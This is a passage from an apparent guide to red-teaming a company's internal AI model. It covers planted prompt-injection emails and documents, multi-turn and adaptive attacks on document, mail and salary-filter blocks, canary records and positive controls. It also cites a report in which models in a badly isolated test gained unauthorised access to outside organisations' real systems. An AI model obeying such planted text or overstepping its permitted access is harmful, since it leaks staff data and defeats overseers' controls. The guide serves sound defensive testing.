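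- The buyer used to work in HR and was still on the list. The block again did its job, but with a wrong list.

A leak caused by a broken search rule needs a different repair from one caused by an unlabelled pay letter, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. A company could show that Block A holds for every labelled document while hundreds of pay letters sit unlabelled in shared folders. The team should therefore write a separate claim about the labels, such as "every pay letter exported from the HR system carries the Restricted label", and ask the HR manager to prove it by checking the files, because hostile prompting cannot establish it.

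The Japanese guide separates the same two problems in its sample risk scenarios. In one, a user's rights in the assistant do not match their rights to a document. In the other, an administrator uploads a document that users should not see. The team testing the guide's sample chatbot left out the mismatch because the chatbot did not manage document permissions. The team kept the mistaken upload and rated it highly feasible because it requires only an administrator's mistake.

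### The test environment

Under the guide, the red team chooses the live system, a staging copy or a development environment for each component. The example company uses a staging copy for most of its tests. The copy has the same model version, system prompt, filter threshold, search rules and mail tool as production, because a result from a system with different settings may not hold in production. It does not contain production's documents, because copying 60 real pay letters into an environment built for attacks would create the exposure that the tests are meant to prevent.

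A copy is also an unreliable guide to permissions, because it lacks the careless folder sharing that builds up over years of use. The team therefore reviews who can open what on the live system separately, without attacking it.

The team needs one test account for each column of the grid that involves signing in. It should create these accounts the way the company creates real ones. If an engineer marks an account as "not HR" by hand, the test skips the process that copies the HR list into the search, which is where a real mistake would probably occur. The account for someone who has left HR should start on the list and then come off it, so the team can check the one-hour limit. AppSec Labs also asks for at least two accounts with equal privileges but different ownership, which here could be two line managers with different teams.

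**Canary records.** The pay letter in the tabletop exercise had a reference number and a proposed raise of 4%. The raise is a poor marker because a model could guess it. A single guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of matching a random eight-digit number, but an assistant that summarises the letter will probably leave the number out. A good canary therefore also contains facts that survive a summary and nobody would guess, such as an invented employee's name beside a raise of 4.37%.

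The team plants four canaries: a labelled letter, an unlabelled twin, an email with the letter attached and a saved summary. Each has a different name and figures, so that a leak can be traced to one copy. If the buyer's answer contains 4.37%, the labelled letter has leaked and Block A has failed. If it contains 3.81%, the leak came from the twin, which had no label. Before any attack, the team checks that the HR account can find every canary, because an empty answer to the buyer means little if the search never indexed the letter. The team also keeps a list of the canaries so that nobody later mistakes one for a real employee's record or tries to pay the person in it.

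The **rules of engagement** set out what the testers may do, to which systems, with which accounts and on which days. The Lilli case shows why they should be explicit. Price told The Stack that, in CodeWall's view, McKinsey's public disclosure policy "counts as explicit authorization", but according to commentary on the case, nobody had confirmed whether the policy covered Lilli's production systems. An internal team can avoid this question by naming each system and having its owner sign the rules. The rules should also cover accidents. A tester who comes across real personal data should stop, note where it was and not copy it.

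The Japanese guide adds that the team should agree in advance whom to call if something breaks, and report a critical flaw immediately instead of waiting for the final report. It also allows the team to ask colleagues to switch off monitoring or ignore alerts during the tests. That is sensible for alarms that only notify someone, but if a monitor can itself interrupt an attack, switching it off means testing a weaker system than the one staff will use. Afterwards the team deletes the temporary accounts and restores every setting, because a block left off by mistake would make the assistant less safe than if it had not been tested.

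One named person can halt the tests at any time, and before the first attack a tester has to show that the halt works. The halt must stop any automated testing tool as well as the assistant, or the tool will keep sending requests. The company can also use the outgoing-mail switch it planned after its tabletop exercise for this purpose.

### Testing the isolation first

The isolation of the test environment is also a block, and if it fails, the tests can harm real people. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described tests in which it had told models they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. In four incidents, the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

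Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside partners who run such evaluations to verify the isolation before each one and to use a monitor that ends any run that leaves the agreed scope. It also recommends phrasing a model's limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. An internal assistant is a far less dangerous subject than a model told to break into computers, but checking the isolation takes little effort and the same reasoning applies, especially if the company uses an AI agent to run its attacks.

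The example company states its isolation claim in the same form as its other claims: nothing in the test environment can reach any outside machine or mailbox except the vendor's model service, because the network blocks the connection. To test this, the team sets up a harmless server and a mailbox outside the environment and confirms from an ordinary computer that both can receive. It then tries to reach them from the orchestrator, the document search, the mail tool and the testers' own machines. Someone has to check the receiving end each time, because an error message at the sending end does not prove nothing arrived.

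This check matters most for Block B. The testers will at some point switch off the mail tool's address check to find out whether their attacks would succeed without it. After that, only the network will stop the assistant's messages from getting out.

A copy of production may also contain production's passwords and keys. The team replaces them, plants a harmless record in production and confirms that the test assistant cannot open it. If any of these attempts succeeds, the team delays the attacks on the three blocks until someone has closed the connection and the team has rerun the whole check.

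## Running the adversarial tests

Once the claims are written down and the isolation works, the red team can attack the example company's assistant in five stages: ordinary requests, known attacks from a library, hostile text planted in documents and mail, conversations over several turns, and attacks revised in response to the block. The early stages take little effort and expose the simplest faults, so specialists don't spend days on a block that fails on an ordinary request.

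In every test, the testers collect the log of retrieved passages, every tool call and its result, the answer before and after the output filter, and anything that arrives in the outside mailbox.

### Ordinary requests

The testers sign in as the buyer and ask questions a buyer might ask, such as how much the company spends on training or who approves a raise. They do not try to deceive the assistant. If the labelled canary letter appears among the retrieved passages, Block A has failed.

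Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 generative AI products by January 2025, names an actor in its description of each test. The actor may be a scammer or a typical user. The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly suggests inventing personas for the expected users, because they help testers think of more varied inputs. The example company can do better by asking a real buyer and a real line manager for a week's worth of questions.

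This stage also includes requests that must keep working. The HR specialist should still get the pay letter, and the buyer should still see the supplier's prices.

Testing with ordinary requests misses faults that only someone looking for them would find, because an honest buyer has no reason to disguise a question or contact the search service directly.

### Known attacks from a library

A library is a collection of attack prompts, usually sorted by type. In some prompts, the user claims authority they don't have. Others place a forbidden request in a story or disguise it through encoding or translation. A program sends the prompts and records the responses, so a run takes little effort and another team can repeat it.

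*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, describes a library of 279 prompts taken from hacking competitions, an industry red-teaming contest and published research. Jannawar ran the prompts against three versions of a purpose-built assistant: one with basic safety instructions, one with a system prompt hardened against injection, and one that added document search to the hardened version.

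| Version | Prompts that applied | Successes, including possible ones | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 197 | 111 | 56% |
| Hardened | 197 | 38 | 19% |
| Hardened, with document search | 249 | 54 | 22% |

The thesis also reports lower rates for the first two versions, 39.8% and 13.6%. These are percentages of all 279 prompts, including 82 that make sense only for an assistant that can search documents.

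The third version is the closest to the example company's assistant. Jannawar planted ten canary strings in restricted documents, and the prompts extracted four of them, including two of the four planted in HR documents. A search that only looks for similar text does not check who may read the results, and Block A is supposed to add that check.

An attack library contains only known attacks, none of them written for this company. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that automated scans report many false successes, and advises having a specialist confirm the results by hand. Testers can use this stage to make a short list of attack types that seem to work, then build on them later.

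### Text planted where the assistant will read it

The third stage tests indirect prompt injection. The testers put a hostile instruction into a supplier's email or a shared document, then use the buyer's account to make a normal request that leads the assistant to it. They check whether the assistant read the instruction, whether the instruction changed an answer or a tool call, and whether a block stopped the changed answer or call.

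*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) measured such attacks across 24 workplace services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each of its 215 scenarios, a user makes a legitimate request that leaves something open, such as who should receive a reply. An attacking model writes the text to plant in a simulated copy of the service, the model under test carries out the request, and a judge model decides whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the attacking model receives the judge's explanation and tries again, up to five attempts in all.

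Without any added filter, the attack success rate ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash, and the other six models were all above 63%. About 65% of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt. Two further attack types almost never worked because the user had set an explicit limit, for example by telling the assistant to update only one field. Testers should therefore include vague requests like "send this to the team", because testing only precise ones will make the assistant look safer than it will be with real staff.

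The rates are too high to serve as estimates for an ordinary workplace. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly succeeded. Their rates also count partial successes. They call the rates an upper bound and treat the ranking of the models as the main result, but the filter affects the ranking too, because selecting scenarios in which Haiku had already failed raises its rate (79.5%) relative to the others. Vendors have since released newer models.

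For Block B, the simulation matters more than the filter, because the simulated services accepted whatever the model sent. A "success" therefore means that the model requested a forbidden action. In the example company, the mail tool could still reject the call, so the testers record separately whether the model called the tool with an outside address and whether a message arrived in the outside mailbox. If the model often makes such calls and no message ever arrives, Block B is holding, and the company knows how heavily it relies on that one check.

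A test can mislead if the assistant never reads the planted text, because then nothing has been tested. In a pilot for AgentRedBench, 15 scenarios needed a second or third attempt, and in about two of them the model had never read the text. Testing one service at a time also misses attacks in which text planted in one service causes an action in another. In 50 additional scenarios of this kind, 34 attacks succeeded against Haiku.

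One of the benchmark's attack types also needs no email. The planted text gets the assistant to include an attacker's link in its answer, and the user clicks on it. The claim for Block B doesn't cover links, so the testers would report this as a gap in the company's protection, not a failure of the block.

### Conversations over several turns

Some attacks need several messages, none of which looks objectionable alone. The attacker may move gradually from a harmless topic to a forbidden one, or collect a secret in pieces. Each answer may also be acceptable on its own, so testers have to read the whole conversation.

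Suppose the salary filter examines each answer separately. The buyer asks for a colleague's pay grade and gets a letter and a number. Two questions later, the buyer asks how the grades work and gets a general description of the pay structure. Neither answer contains the colleague's salary, but the buyer may be able to work it out to within a few hundred euros by combining them.

Conversations can also undermine Block A, even though it doesn't depend on wording. Suppose an HR specialist asks for a pay letter in the morning, and the search correctly returns it. At noon the specialist moves to purchasing, and in the afternoon they reopen the conversation and ask about the letter. The text is already in the conversation, so the assistant can answer without a new search, bypassing the enforcement point. The claim allows one hour after the HR list changes, so the testers need to try this after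 that hour has passed.

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, attacked Meta's Llama Scout model with several automated methods. They report that gradual escalation over a conversation succeeded 100% of the time, with an average of 9.4 trials per goal. A method that searches through variations of a prompt succeeded 96% of the time but needed an average of 25.4 trials. These results support including conversations in the campaign, but they don't predict how an assistant with blocks around it would perform, because the goals were mostly to make a bare model produce harmful content.

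Long conversations take time to run and read, and there are too many possible ones to sample well. A team that starts every test in a fresh chat will also miss anything that carries over between sessions, such as a hostile instruction copied into a saved summary.

### Attacks revised against the defence

In an adaptive attack, the tester starts from what is known about the block, watches what it stops, and revises the attack in response. The tester then records whether any version succeeded and, if one did, how many attempts came before it.

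Jannawar automated this with an evolutionary method. In each round, the program sends the assistant up to 20 prompts and scores each response between 0 and 1. It keeps the best prompts, and a second language model rewrites them for the next round to improve the parts of the score where they did worst. A score of 0.85 counts as a breakthrough. Against the three versions of the assistant, the program reached that score in the third, fifth and fourth rounds, so each breakthrough took at most 100 prompts.

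The results include no target that resisted the whole library, although the thesis's abstract claims that these evolved prompts succeeded against such targets. Even the hardened version had already failed against 38 library prompts. Each version also had only one evolutionary run, and scoring relied on keywords and text patterns, so a password the model made up could count as a leak. The experiment shows that automated revision takes few resources, but it provides little evidence of how much revision adds to a library.

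A smaller result in the same thesis is more informative because it compares attacks written before and after seeing how the system responds. Of ten prompts aimed at the document search, four worked. Jannawar studied the partial results and wrote ten more, of which seven worked. With ten prompts in each set, the difference could be luck.

Dingeto and Leeney separated the effect of revising an attack from the effect of merely repeating it. They used 96 scenarios against Haiku:

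| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 55% |
| The same text, up to three attempts | 69% |
| Revised after each failure, up to three attempts | 77% |

Repeating an attack unchanged added almost 14 points to its success rate, so a single failure doesn't show that the attack is blocked. Revising the attack added another 8 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +21, so the true effect of revision in this experiment could be zero. However, the model had no separate defence, and fixed text already worked more than half the time, so revision had less room to help than it would against a block that stops nearly every known attack.

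### Why passing a library says little

Testing against a library of prompts shows how a block handles those prompts, but an attacker needs only one attack that works and can choose it after seeing the block. A block can therefore score well on the library and still be easy to get past. A developer who adds a rule for every library prompt that succeeds will eventually get a perfect score, but the underlying weakness may be unchanged.

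In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

In AgentRedBench, Dingeto and Leeney trained a filter to detect planted instructions, and it reduced attack success on Haiku from 87% to 11%. They measured this by turning the filter on and resending, unchanged, attacks that had worked without it, so the 11% describes an attacker who doesn't know the filter exists. The filter also caught 99% of test attacks written by the models that had supplied its training examples, but only 86% and 90% of those written by two other models.

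How far this argument applies depends on the enforcement point. It applies fully to Block C, a classifier that an attacker can probe with new phrasings, but differently to Blocks A and B. Block A's access check ignores wording, so testers who rephrase a question a thousand times are repeating the same test. An adaptive attacker would leave the wording alone and look for another route, such as an unlabelled copy, a pasted link or a mailing list with an outside member.

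### How strong an attacker to test against

No company faces every possible attacker, so the company has to choose an attacker budget for the test: how many attempts the attacker gets, what they know about the block, whether they see the results, and how much skill and computing power they have. Somebody with unlimited attempts will probably get a salary figure past any classifier, so Block C would fail every test without limits, and the result wouldn't help the company decide whether to release it.

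For the example company, three attackers seem realistic:

- A curious employee makes a few dozen attempts in the chat and sees every answer, but doesn't know how the filter works.
- A hostile supplier can send emails but doesn't see what the assistant does with them.
- An insider with a script knows the design and can make thousands of attempts until somebody notices.

The supplier may be a stronger attacker than it looks on this list. Dingeto and Leeney gave their attacking model feedback after each attempt, reasoning that an outsider could practise against the same services and the same class of model. A supplier who rents the same commercial assistant could refine an attack that way and then send it in a single email.

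I find the budget reply convincing in principle, but it is easy to abuse. A company could pick a small budget because it knows the block will hold against it. The company should write the budget into the claim before testing starts. Readily available automation also raises the minimum budget. If 100 requests are enough for an evolutionary attack, "a curious employee" should probably include one who has downloaded a tool that runs it. A limit on requests per hour can lower the real attacker's budget, but the limit then becomes part of the block, so the team has to test it too.

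### People, libraries and automated attackers

| | People | Fixed library | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Skilled time for every attempt | Building and updating the collection | Model usage, setting goals, checking results |
| Coverage | Narrow, and shaped by the testers' habits | Broad across known types, and the same each time | Many variations on the goals it receives |
| Failures it is good at finding | Faults in how the parts of this system fit together | Known weaknesses | Phrasings that nobody had thought of |
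| Failures it tends to miss | Types that the tester doesn't know or has no time for | Anything new or specific to the company | Routes outside its instructions |

Jannawar compared automated and manual testing of the hardened assistant. The automated suite took about 18 minutes, found its first failure after 3 minutes, and recorded 34 clear successes. Manual testing took an hour, found its first failure after 12 minutes, and recorded 16 clear successes. The suite covered five categories of risk, while the manual session covered three.

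These figures overstate the suite's advantage. It recorded more than twice as many findings in a third of the time, but the thesis counts only four that the manual session had missed, so many of the 34 must be repeated hits on weaknesses that the manual session also found. The manual session also produced one finding that the suite missed. The 18 minutes exclude the work of building the library.

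Dheekonda and colleagues make a larger claim for automation. They work for Dreadnode, which sells the tool they describe. An operator states a goal in plain language, and an AI agent chooses the attacks, runs them and reports the results. Against Llama Scout, the agent ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, without anyone writing code. The paper's subtitle describes a change "from weeks to hours", but the researchers did not compare the agent with an expert team on the same task. They also say that a full assessment takes days in their own operations.

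The headline success rate of 85% seems to include attacks that the model refused. The tool classed 401 of the 674 attacks as full successes, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals, which gives a rate of 62% even with the partial successes. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" as a share of the 674 attacks. Only 421 attacks got full or partial compliance, so at least 152 findings seem to come from refused attacks. A company that buys such a tool should ask what its success rate counts before comparing it with other figures.

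More importantly, the target model had no document search, permissions or mail tool, so hours of automated attacks on a model like it would leave Blocks A and B untested.

Automated attackers, like libraries, are limited by what people give them. Jannawar concedes that the evolutionary program's attacks are only as creative as its starting prompts, and Dingeto and Leeney found that when a model simply refused to use a tool, further attempts produced rewordings but no new strategy. Automated attackers can also fail without anyone noticing. If Jannawar's program sends requests faster than the assistant accepts them, it scores the resulting error messages as failed attacks, so the faulty test makes the block look strong.

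The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends combining all three methods. Testers start with a library because it is efficient. Specialists then follow up by hand, with AI agents helping them generate variations. The agents sometimes find a path the specialists hadn't considered.

### Two published procedures

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide divides a red-teaming project into 15 steps, with five for planning, five for the attacks and five for reporting and repair. The institute revised the guide in March 2025 after trying the method on an assistant that could search documents.

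The guide's attack steps start from risk scenarios, which describe what could go wrong and what damage would follow. For each scenario, the team plans attacks to test whether hostile input can reach the model, whether the model then produces something forbidden, and whether that output gets past the later checks and does harm. The team first runs general attack prompts to learn which types work, then builds attacks for this system from the successful types, and finally runs them against the whole system. According to the guide, this order saves time because many scenarios share the same opening moves, which can be tested once.

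OWASP published an earlier guide in January 2025. OWASP (2025) described its range as running from weaknesses in the model to problems in how a system fits together. The newer GenAI Red Teaming Manual, listed on OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page, has eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes them in this order:

1. planning and scoping;
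2. reconnaissance, in which testers learn what they can about the system from outside;
3. mapping every point where someone could reach or influence the system;
4. exploitation, meaning the attacks themselves;
5. persistence and escalation;
6. measuring the impact;
7. evaluation and reporting;
8. remediation.

Version 1.0 was still open for public comment in July 2026, so details may change.

The two procedures agree on most of the sequence. Both put scope and architecture before attacks, treat the model as one part of a larger system, and continue until someone has fixed the faults. The Japanese guide is more useful on the attacks because it explains how to adapt a general attack library to a specific assistant. OWASP's manual, unlike the Japanese guide, has a separate phase for persistence, in which testers check whether a compromise can outlast a chat by corrupting the assistant's memory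 or tools. The example company needs this phase because staff can save summaries that the assistant will later reread.

Reconnaissance matters less to an internal team. NeuralTrust's example is working out which model a system uses from how it refuses requests, but an internal team can look that up in the company's own contract. Neither procedure has a separate stage for testing ordinary requests, although these may be the most likely source of a leak when an assistant has 5,000 honest users.

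### A campaign for the three blocks

The example company gives the campaign ten working days and two testers. The testers spend one day on ordinary requests, one on the library, two on planted text, one on conversations, and four on revised attacks. They confirm the results by hand on the last day.

| Stage | Block A: Restricted documents | Block B: outside email | Block C: salary figures |
|---|---|---|---|
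| Ordinary requests | Everyday questions from every account, on every route in the grid | Requests to email colleagues, teams and mailing lists | Questions about budgets, raises and supplier prices |
| Library | A few prompts of each type, since wording shouldn't matter | A few of each type, asking for a message to the outside mailbox | The whole library, rewritten to ask about pay |
| Planted text | Instructions in a shared document to fetch the pay letter | A supplier's email that tries to change the recipient | Instructions to present pay in an unusual form |
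| Several turns | A conversation that continues after the account leaves HR | A recipient who changes partway through | Pay details requested in pieces |
| Revised attacks | Other routes: direct requests to the search service, unlabelled copies, pasted links | Other routes: mailing lists, forwarding rules and unusual address formats, sent straight to the mail tool | An automated attacker first, then a specialist who knows how the filter works |

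Block C gets most of the automated attempts because its weaknesses are in wording. For Blocks A and B, the testers spend their time on the last row, which requires understanding how the company's systems connect. They use the canary pay letters throughout.

The team doesn't repair anything while a stage is running. Jannawar suspected that some targets had changed during testing, because techniques that had partly worked began to fail. Afterwards, nobody could say what the earlier results applied to. If Block A fails on an ordinary request, the testers report it at once and stop work on Block A. They continue with the other two blocks during the repair, then restart Block A from the first stage.

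One test belongs in the plan although it fits none of the columns. A buyer plants an instruction in a shared document. Later, an HR specialist asks the assistant to summarise that document along with some pay letters, and the instruction leads the assistant to email the letters to the buyer. The document search returns the letters because the specialist works in HR. The mail tool sends them because the buyer has a company address. The salary filter misses them because it checks only answers in the chat. Every block works as designed, but a Restricted document still reaches someone outside HR.

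If the attack succeeds, rewording the system prompt won't be enough. The company could make the mail tool check whether each recipient may open the documents used to write the message, or it could require the specialist to approve the actual text and recipient before the message is sent. Either measure would be a fourth block and would need its own claim and campaign.

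## What counts as proof that a block works

Early in the campaign, a tester at the example company signs in as the buyer, asks for the canary pay letter and gets the answer "I couldn't find that". That answer alone doesn't justify recording a pass for Block A, the search rule that hides Restricted documents from staff outside HR. The search may never have indexed the letter, in which case the assistant would have given the same answer without the block. That would be an empty pass, where the attack fails for a reason unrelated to the block.

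### Empty passes

An assistant has many parts, and a fault in almost any of them also stops an attack.

| What really happened | What the tester sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The index does not contain the letter | "I couldn't find that" | The HR account cannot find the letter either |
| The model refused without searching | A refusal | The log contains no search for this question |
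| The mail tool's password had expired | An apology, and no message in the outside mailbox | An ordinary email to a colleague fails too |
| The buyer could not open the folder anyway | No results | The buyer cannot open the file directly |
| The assistant never read the planted email | A normal answer | The email is missing from the retrieval log |
| Another block stopped the attack first | A warning or a refusal | The log of the block under test has no entry |

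In ordinary administration, a rule that never fires also looks the same in the list of policies as one that works. *Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites* (Bertram, 2026) describes a rule meant to stop staff from pasting sensitive data into public chatbots. The policy exists, the laptop is enrolled and the test document contains a valid social security number, but the paste still goes through. Bertram therefore advises administrators not to sign off until they have seen at least one blocked paste in the activity log.

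A tester learns more by recording whether the user's legitimate task succeeded as well as whether the attack did. *SkillHarm* (2026), a study of attacks hidden in the reusable instructions that agents load, uses these two results to sort every run into four outcomes. If the task succeeds and the attack fails, the run may be a real pass. If both fail, a tester should first suspect a broken tool. But a completed task doesn't prove that the attack failed. When a fixed planted attack succeeded, the agents also finished the user's task 48.1% of the time on average, so a user could have received a good answer even though the attack worked.

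### The positive control

The best protection against an empty pass is a positive control, a run with the block switched off. For example, a planted supplier email might try to make the assistant send a message to the testers' outside mailbox. If the message arrives when Block B's address check is off but not when it is on, and nothing else changed between the two runs, the check probably stopped it. If the message doesn't arrive even with the check off, the attack never worked, and its failure against Block B is not evidence that the block works.

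Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025) gives a small example. The tester first searched for three confidential documents whose labels the blocking rule did not cover, and Copilot found all three. The tester then gave two of them labels that the rule did cover and repeated the search. Copilot found only the third, which showed that the search still worked. The post doesn't present this as a full test, and the preview version produced no audit records to confirm which component removed the two documents.

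Only one thing should change between the runs, and hidden differences are easy to introduce. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, records Copilot's answer before the policy exists and repeats the same prompt afterwards. The test user must be able to open both the blocked file and the comparison file, or ordinary permissions could produce the empty answer. Copilot can also work with an encrypted file only if the user has the rights to view it and extract its text. Without the extraction right, Copilot will fail to summarise the file even if the blocking rule does nothing.

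Test results also depend on timing. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that some new policies took much longer to start working than the four hours Microsoft allows. A tester who attacks too soon after switching a block on may report a failure that would have disappeared by the end of the week. Conversely, if the block is still active when the tester runs the positive control, a working attack will appear to fail.

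For this reason, the example company runs each important attack with the block on, then off, then on again. The last run helps rule out some other change as the cause of the different results, and it confirms that the testers restored the block. The model's behaviour is partly random, so the testers need to repeat each step.

Some blocks cannot be turned off. For example, a company that rents its model usually cannot disable the vendor's built-in classifiers. It can still compare closely matched cases, such as a labelled letter and an unlabelled copy, but it has to make sure that the label is the only relevant difference.

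### Following the attempt to the place where it stopped

A positive control shows that an attack can work. The team also needs evidence that this particular attempt reached the enforcement point and that the block stopped it there.

The ordinary retrieval log is not quite enough to prove that Block A works. It lists only the passages that the search returned, so it doesn't show whether the label rule removed a missing letter or the letter never matched the question. The search engineer therefore adds a second entry for each search, listing every document that matched and any rule that removed it. This entry reveals titles, so it needs the same protection as the documents.

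For Block B, an attempt reaches the enforcement point when the model calls the mail tool with an outside address. If the model refuses, the mail tool has nothing to check. The testers could reword the attack until the model makes the call, but sending the forbidden call straight to the tool is quicker. It is also a fairer test, because the claim for Block B does not depend on the model refusing.

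Testers then check the outcome at the protected resource and ignore what the assistant reports about it. A statement such as "I have not sent anything" is generated text and may be wrong. *MMSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, counts an attack as successful only if there is execution evidence, such as a structured tool call. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) similarly uses scripts to check the execution trace, and counts a hijacking attempt as successful if it had any unauthorised effect.

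Where testers look for proof depends on what the block is claimed to do. For Block B, they check the outside mailbox, because a tool call alone is not enough evidence. Mail can sit in a queue, so they wait for a fixed period, then send the mailbox an ordinary message from elsewhere to confirm that it is still receiving. For Block A, they check the text that the search passes to the model. For Block C, they check the answer on the buyer's screen, because the salary filter is supposed to keep figures from appearing there.

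A warning in the chat window may not identify the rule that blocked the content. Since July 2026, Copilot has shown one standard message when a data loss prevention policy restricts content, according to Microsoft (2026). Earlier messages varied, so the new wording makes it easier to recognise that some policy acted. But the same message covers labelled files, sensitive prompts and external emails, so a tester who triggers it still has to find out which rule was responsible.

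The log needed to show that a block acted may not exist. Microsoft (2025) announced a preview of label blocking for emails, without support for alerts, audit records or policy simulation. A customer could have carefully compared results with the rule on and off, but would have had no record of the rule acting in a given case. Testers cannot make up for a missing log, so it is worth knowing about before approving a product.

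### What must keep working

A benign control is a legitimate request that must still work while the block is on. The grid already includes one, the HR specialist's request for the pay letter. Another is the buyer's request for the company's published pay policy. The policy resembles the letter but has no Restricted label, so the search should return it.

Benign controls are most useful close to the boundary. An email to the warehouse team shows that the mail tool works, but an email to the company's recently acquired subsidiary better tests whether the tool has the right list of domains. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data*, applies the same idea to a rule that stops Copilot from searching the web when a prompt contains sensitive data. Bertram runs one prompt that should trigger the rule and one that should not, then checks the audit log for the block.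 If Copilot returns nothing for the first prompt, the block is too broad, because the rule is meant to stop only the web search and Copilot should still answer from internal documents.

The team should also try any action staff would need in an emergency. Willison (2026) discusses a case where a safety classifier let a coding agent start a malicious process, then blocked the agent's command to stop it. At the example company, the equivalent mistake would be a mail block that also stopped the assistant from alerting the security team.

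Every route in the claim needs its own valid pass. Some controls can cover several routes; for example, one check that the index contains the letter serves every route that uses the document search. But the tester has to repeat the attack and read the result for each route.

### Blocks A and B, worked through

The team puts the conditions together in a plan for each block.

| Condition | Block A: Restricted documents | Block B: outside email |
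|---|---|---|
| The attack works with the block off | The search returns the labelled canary letter to the buyer | The message arrives in the outside mailbox |
| The attempt reaches the block | The letter is among the documents that matched the buyer's question | The mail tool receives a call with the outside address |
| Testers read the outcome at the resource | The text passed to the model contains nothing from the letter | The outside mailbox stays empty after the waiting period |
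| A log identifies the layer | The search log names the label rule | The tool's log gives the address check as the reason for rejection |
| Legitimate requests work | HR gets the letter, and the buyer gets the pay policy | An email to the warehouse team arrives |
| Every route has been tried | Chat, mail folders, attachments, saved summaries, links, open files and direct requests to the search service | Individual addresses, mailing lists, forwarding rules and direct calls to the tool |

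Suppose Block A passes in the chat. The HR account finds the letter, the buyer's search matches it, and the label rule removes it before the model receives anything. With the rule off, the same question brings up the letter and the assistant quotes the 4.37% raise. Turning the rule back on removes the letter again, so the pass is valid for the chat.

The tester, still signed in as the buyer, then pastes a shared link to the letter into the same chat, and the assistant summarises it. As the grid suggested, the search rule could not apply on this route. Block A has therefore failed there, despite the earlier pass.

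Runs with Block B's address check off and on are hard to compare because the model may not follow the planted instruction both times. For example, with the check off, the planted email works and a message reaches the outside mailbox. With the check on, the model happens to ignore the instruction, so the mail tool receives no forbidden call. The tester should record that the attack never reached Block B in that run. For an exact comparison, the team saves the tool call from the successful run and resends it to the tool with the check on. If the tool rejects the call and the mailbox stays empty, the team has isolated the effect of the check from variation in the model's behavior.

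Sending a saved call this way tests only the claim itself, not whether a real attack would reach the tool. The team also keeps the full attacks, because they can reveal a route to the mailbox that a saved call would miss, such as an internal mailing list with an outside member. Whether a message that gets out by such a route counts against Block B depends on whether the company chose the broad claim or the narrower one.

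### Grades of evidence

A company rarely has complete evidence for every route, especially when a vendor runs the block. The table below ranks the evidence it might have, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant replies that it cannot do this | Very little | The reply is generated text, and another user or wording may get a different one |
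| The settings page lists the policy as active | Somebody configured a rule | The rule may not apply, or may never fire |
| A simulation lists the items that the rule matches | The rule recognises the right items | Nothing was enforced |
| An attack failed | Something stopped this attempt | It may be an empty pass |
| An attack failed while legitimate requests worked | The system was running | The attack might have failed without the block |
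| The same attack succeeded with the block off | The block probably made the difference | Another setting may have changed, or another layer may have acted |
| In addition, the log names the block and the protected resource is untouched | The block stopped this attack on this route | Other routes and attacks remain untested |
| In addition, the same holds on every route in the claim, against attackers who know the design | The claim held for the tested version | Later changes, or an attack that nobody tried |

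Microsoft recommends running a new data loss prevention policy in simulation mode first, to see which items it affects without enforcing anything. This is a good way to find rules that match too much or too little. It comes low in the table because it tests only whether a rule matches the right documents, and the software that should act on a correct match can still fail to do so.

The order is not rigid. A log entry that names the address check, together with an empty mailbox, is strong evidence about one message even without a positive control. A company short of time should still run one complete set of controls on each route rather than hundreds more attacks in the chat.

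### The Copilot label failure

The Microsoft 365 Copilot error of early 2026 shows how much a test's route can matter. Companies had labelled emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to keep Copilot from processing them. Copilot Chat still summarised labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), written by Tony Redmond, and The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* give most of the timeline:

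| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem, according to Redmond |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues service alert CW1226324 and, within three hours of logging the problem, identifies a "code issue" and starts to deploy a fix |
| 10 February | Microsoft says the fix is still rolling out |
| 13 February | Redmond publishes an account that includes a test |
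| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users |
| 19 February | Some users say the fix works, and Microsoft is still monitoring its arrival in the remaining systems |

The error lasted nearly two weeks, perhaps longer, before the alert. Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January, but The Stack could not establish whether that was when an update broke the block or when users first noticed. If Redmond is right that it was the date of the first reports, the error already existed by then. Redmond also asked whether it had always existed or a later change had introduced it. Microsoft explained briefly that a code issue let Copilot pick up items in the two folders despite their labels, which doesn't establish when the error began.

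In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft states that Copilot could return content from labelled emails that the user had written and that were in the Drafts and Sent Items folders of desktop Outlook. It says nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". England's National Health Service, whose support site carried the alert, told the BBC that the content of any processed emails stayed with their creators and that no patient information was exposed, according to the news site TahawulTech.

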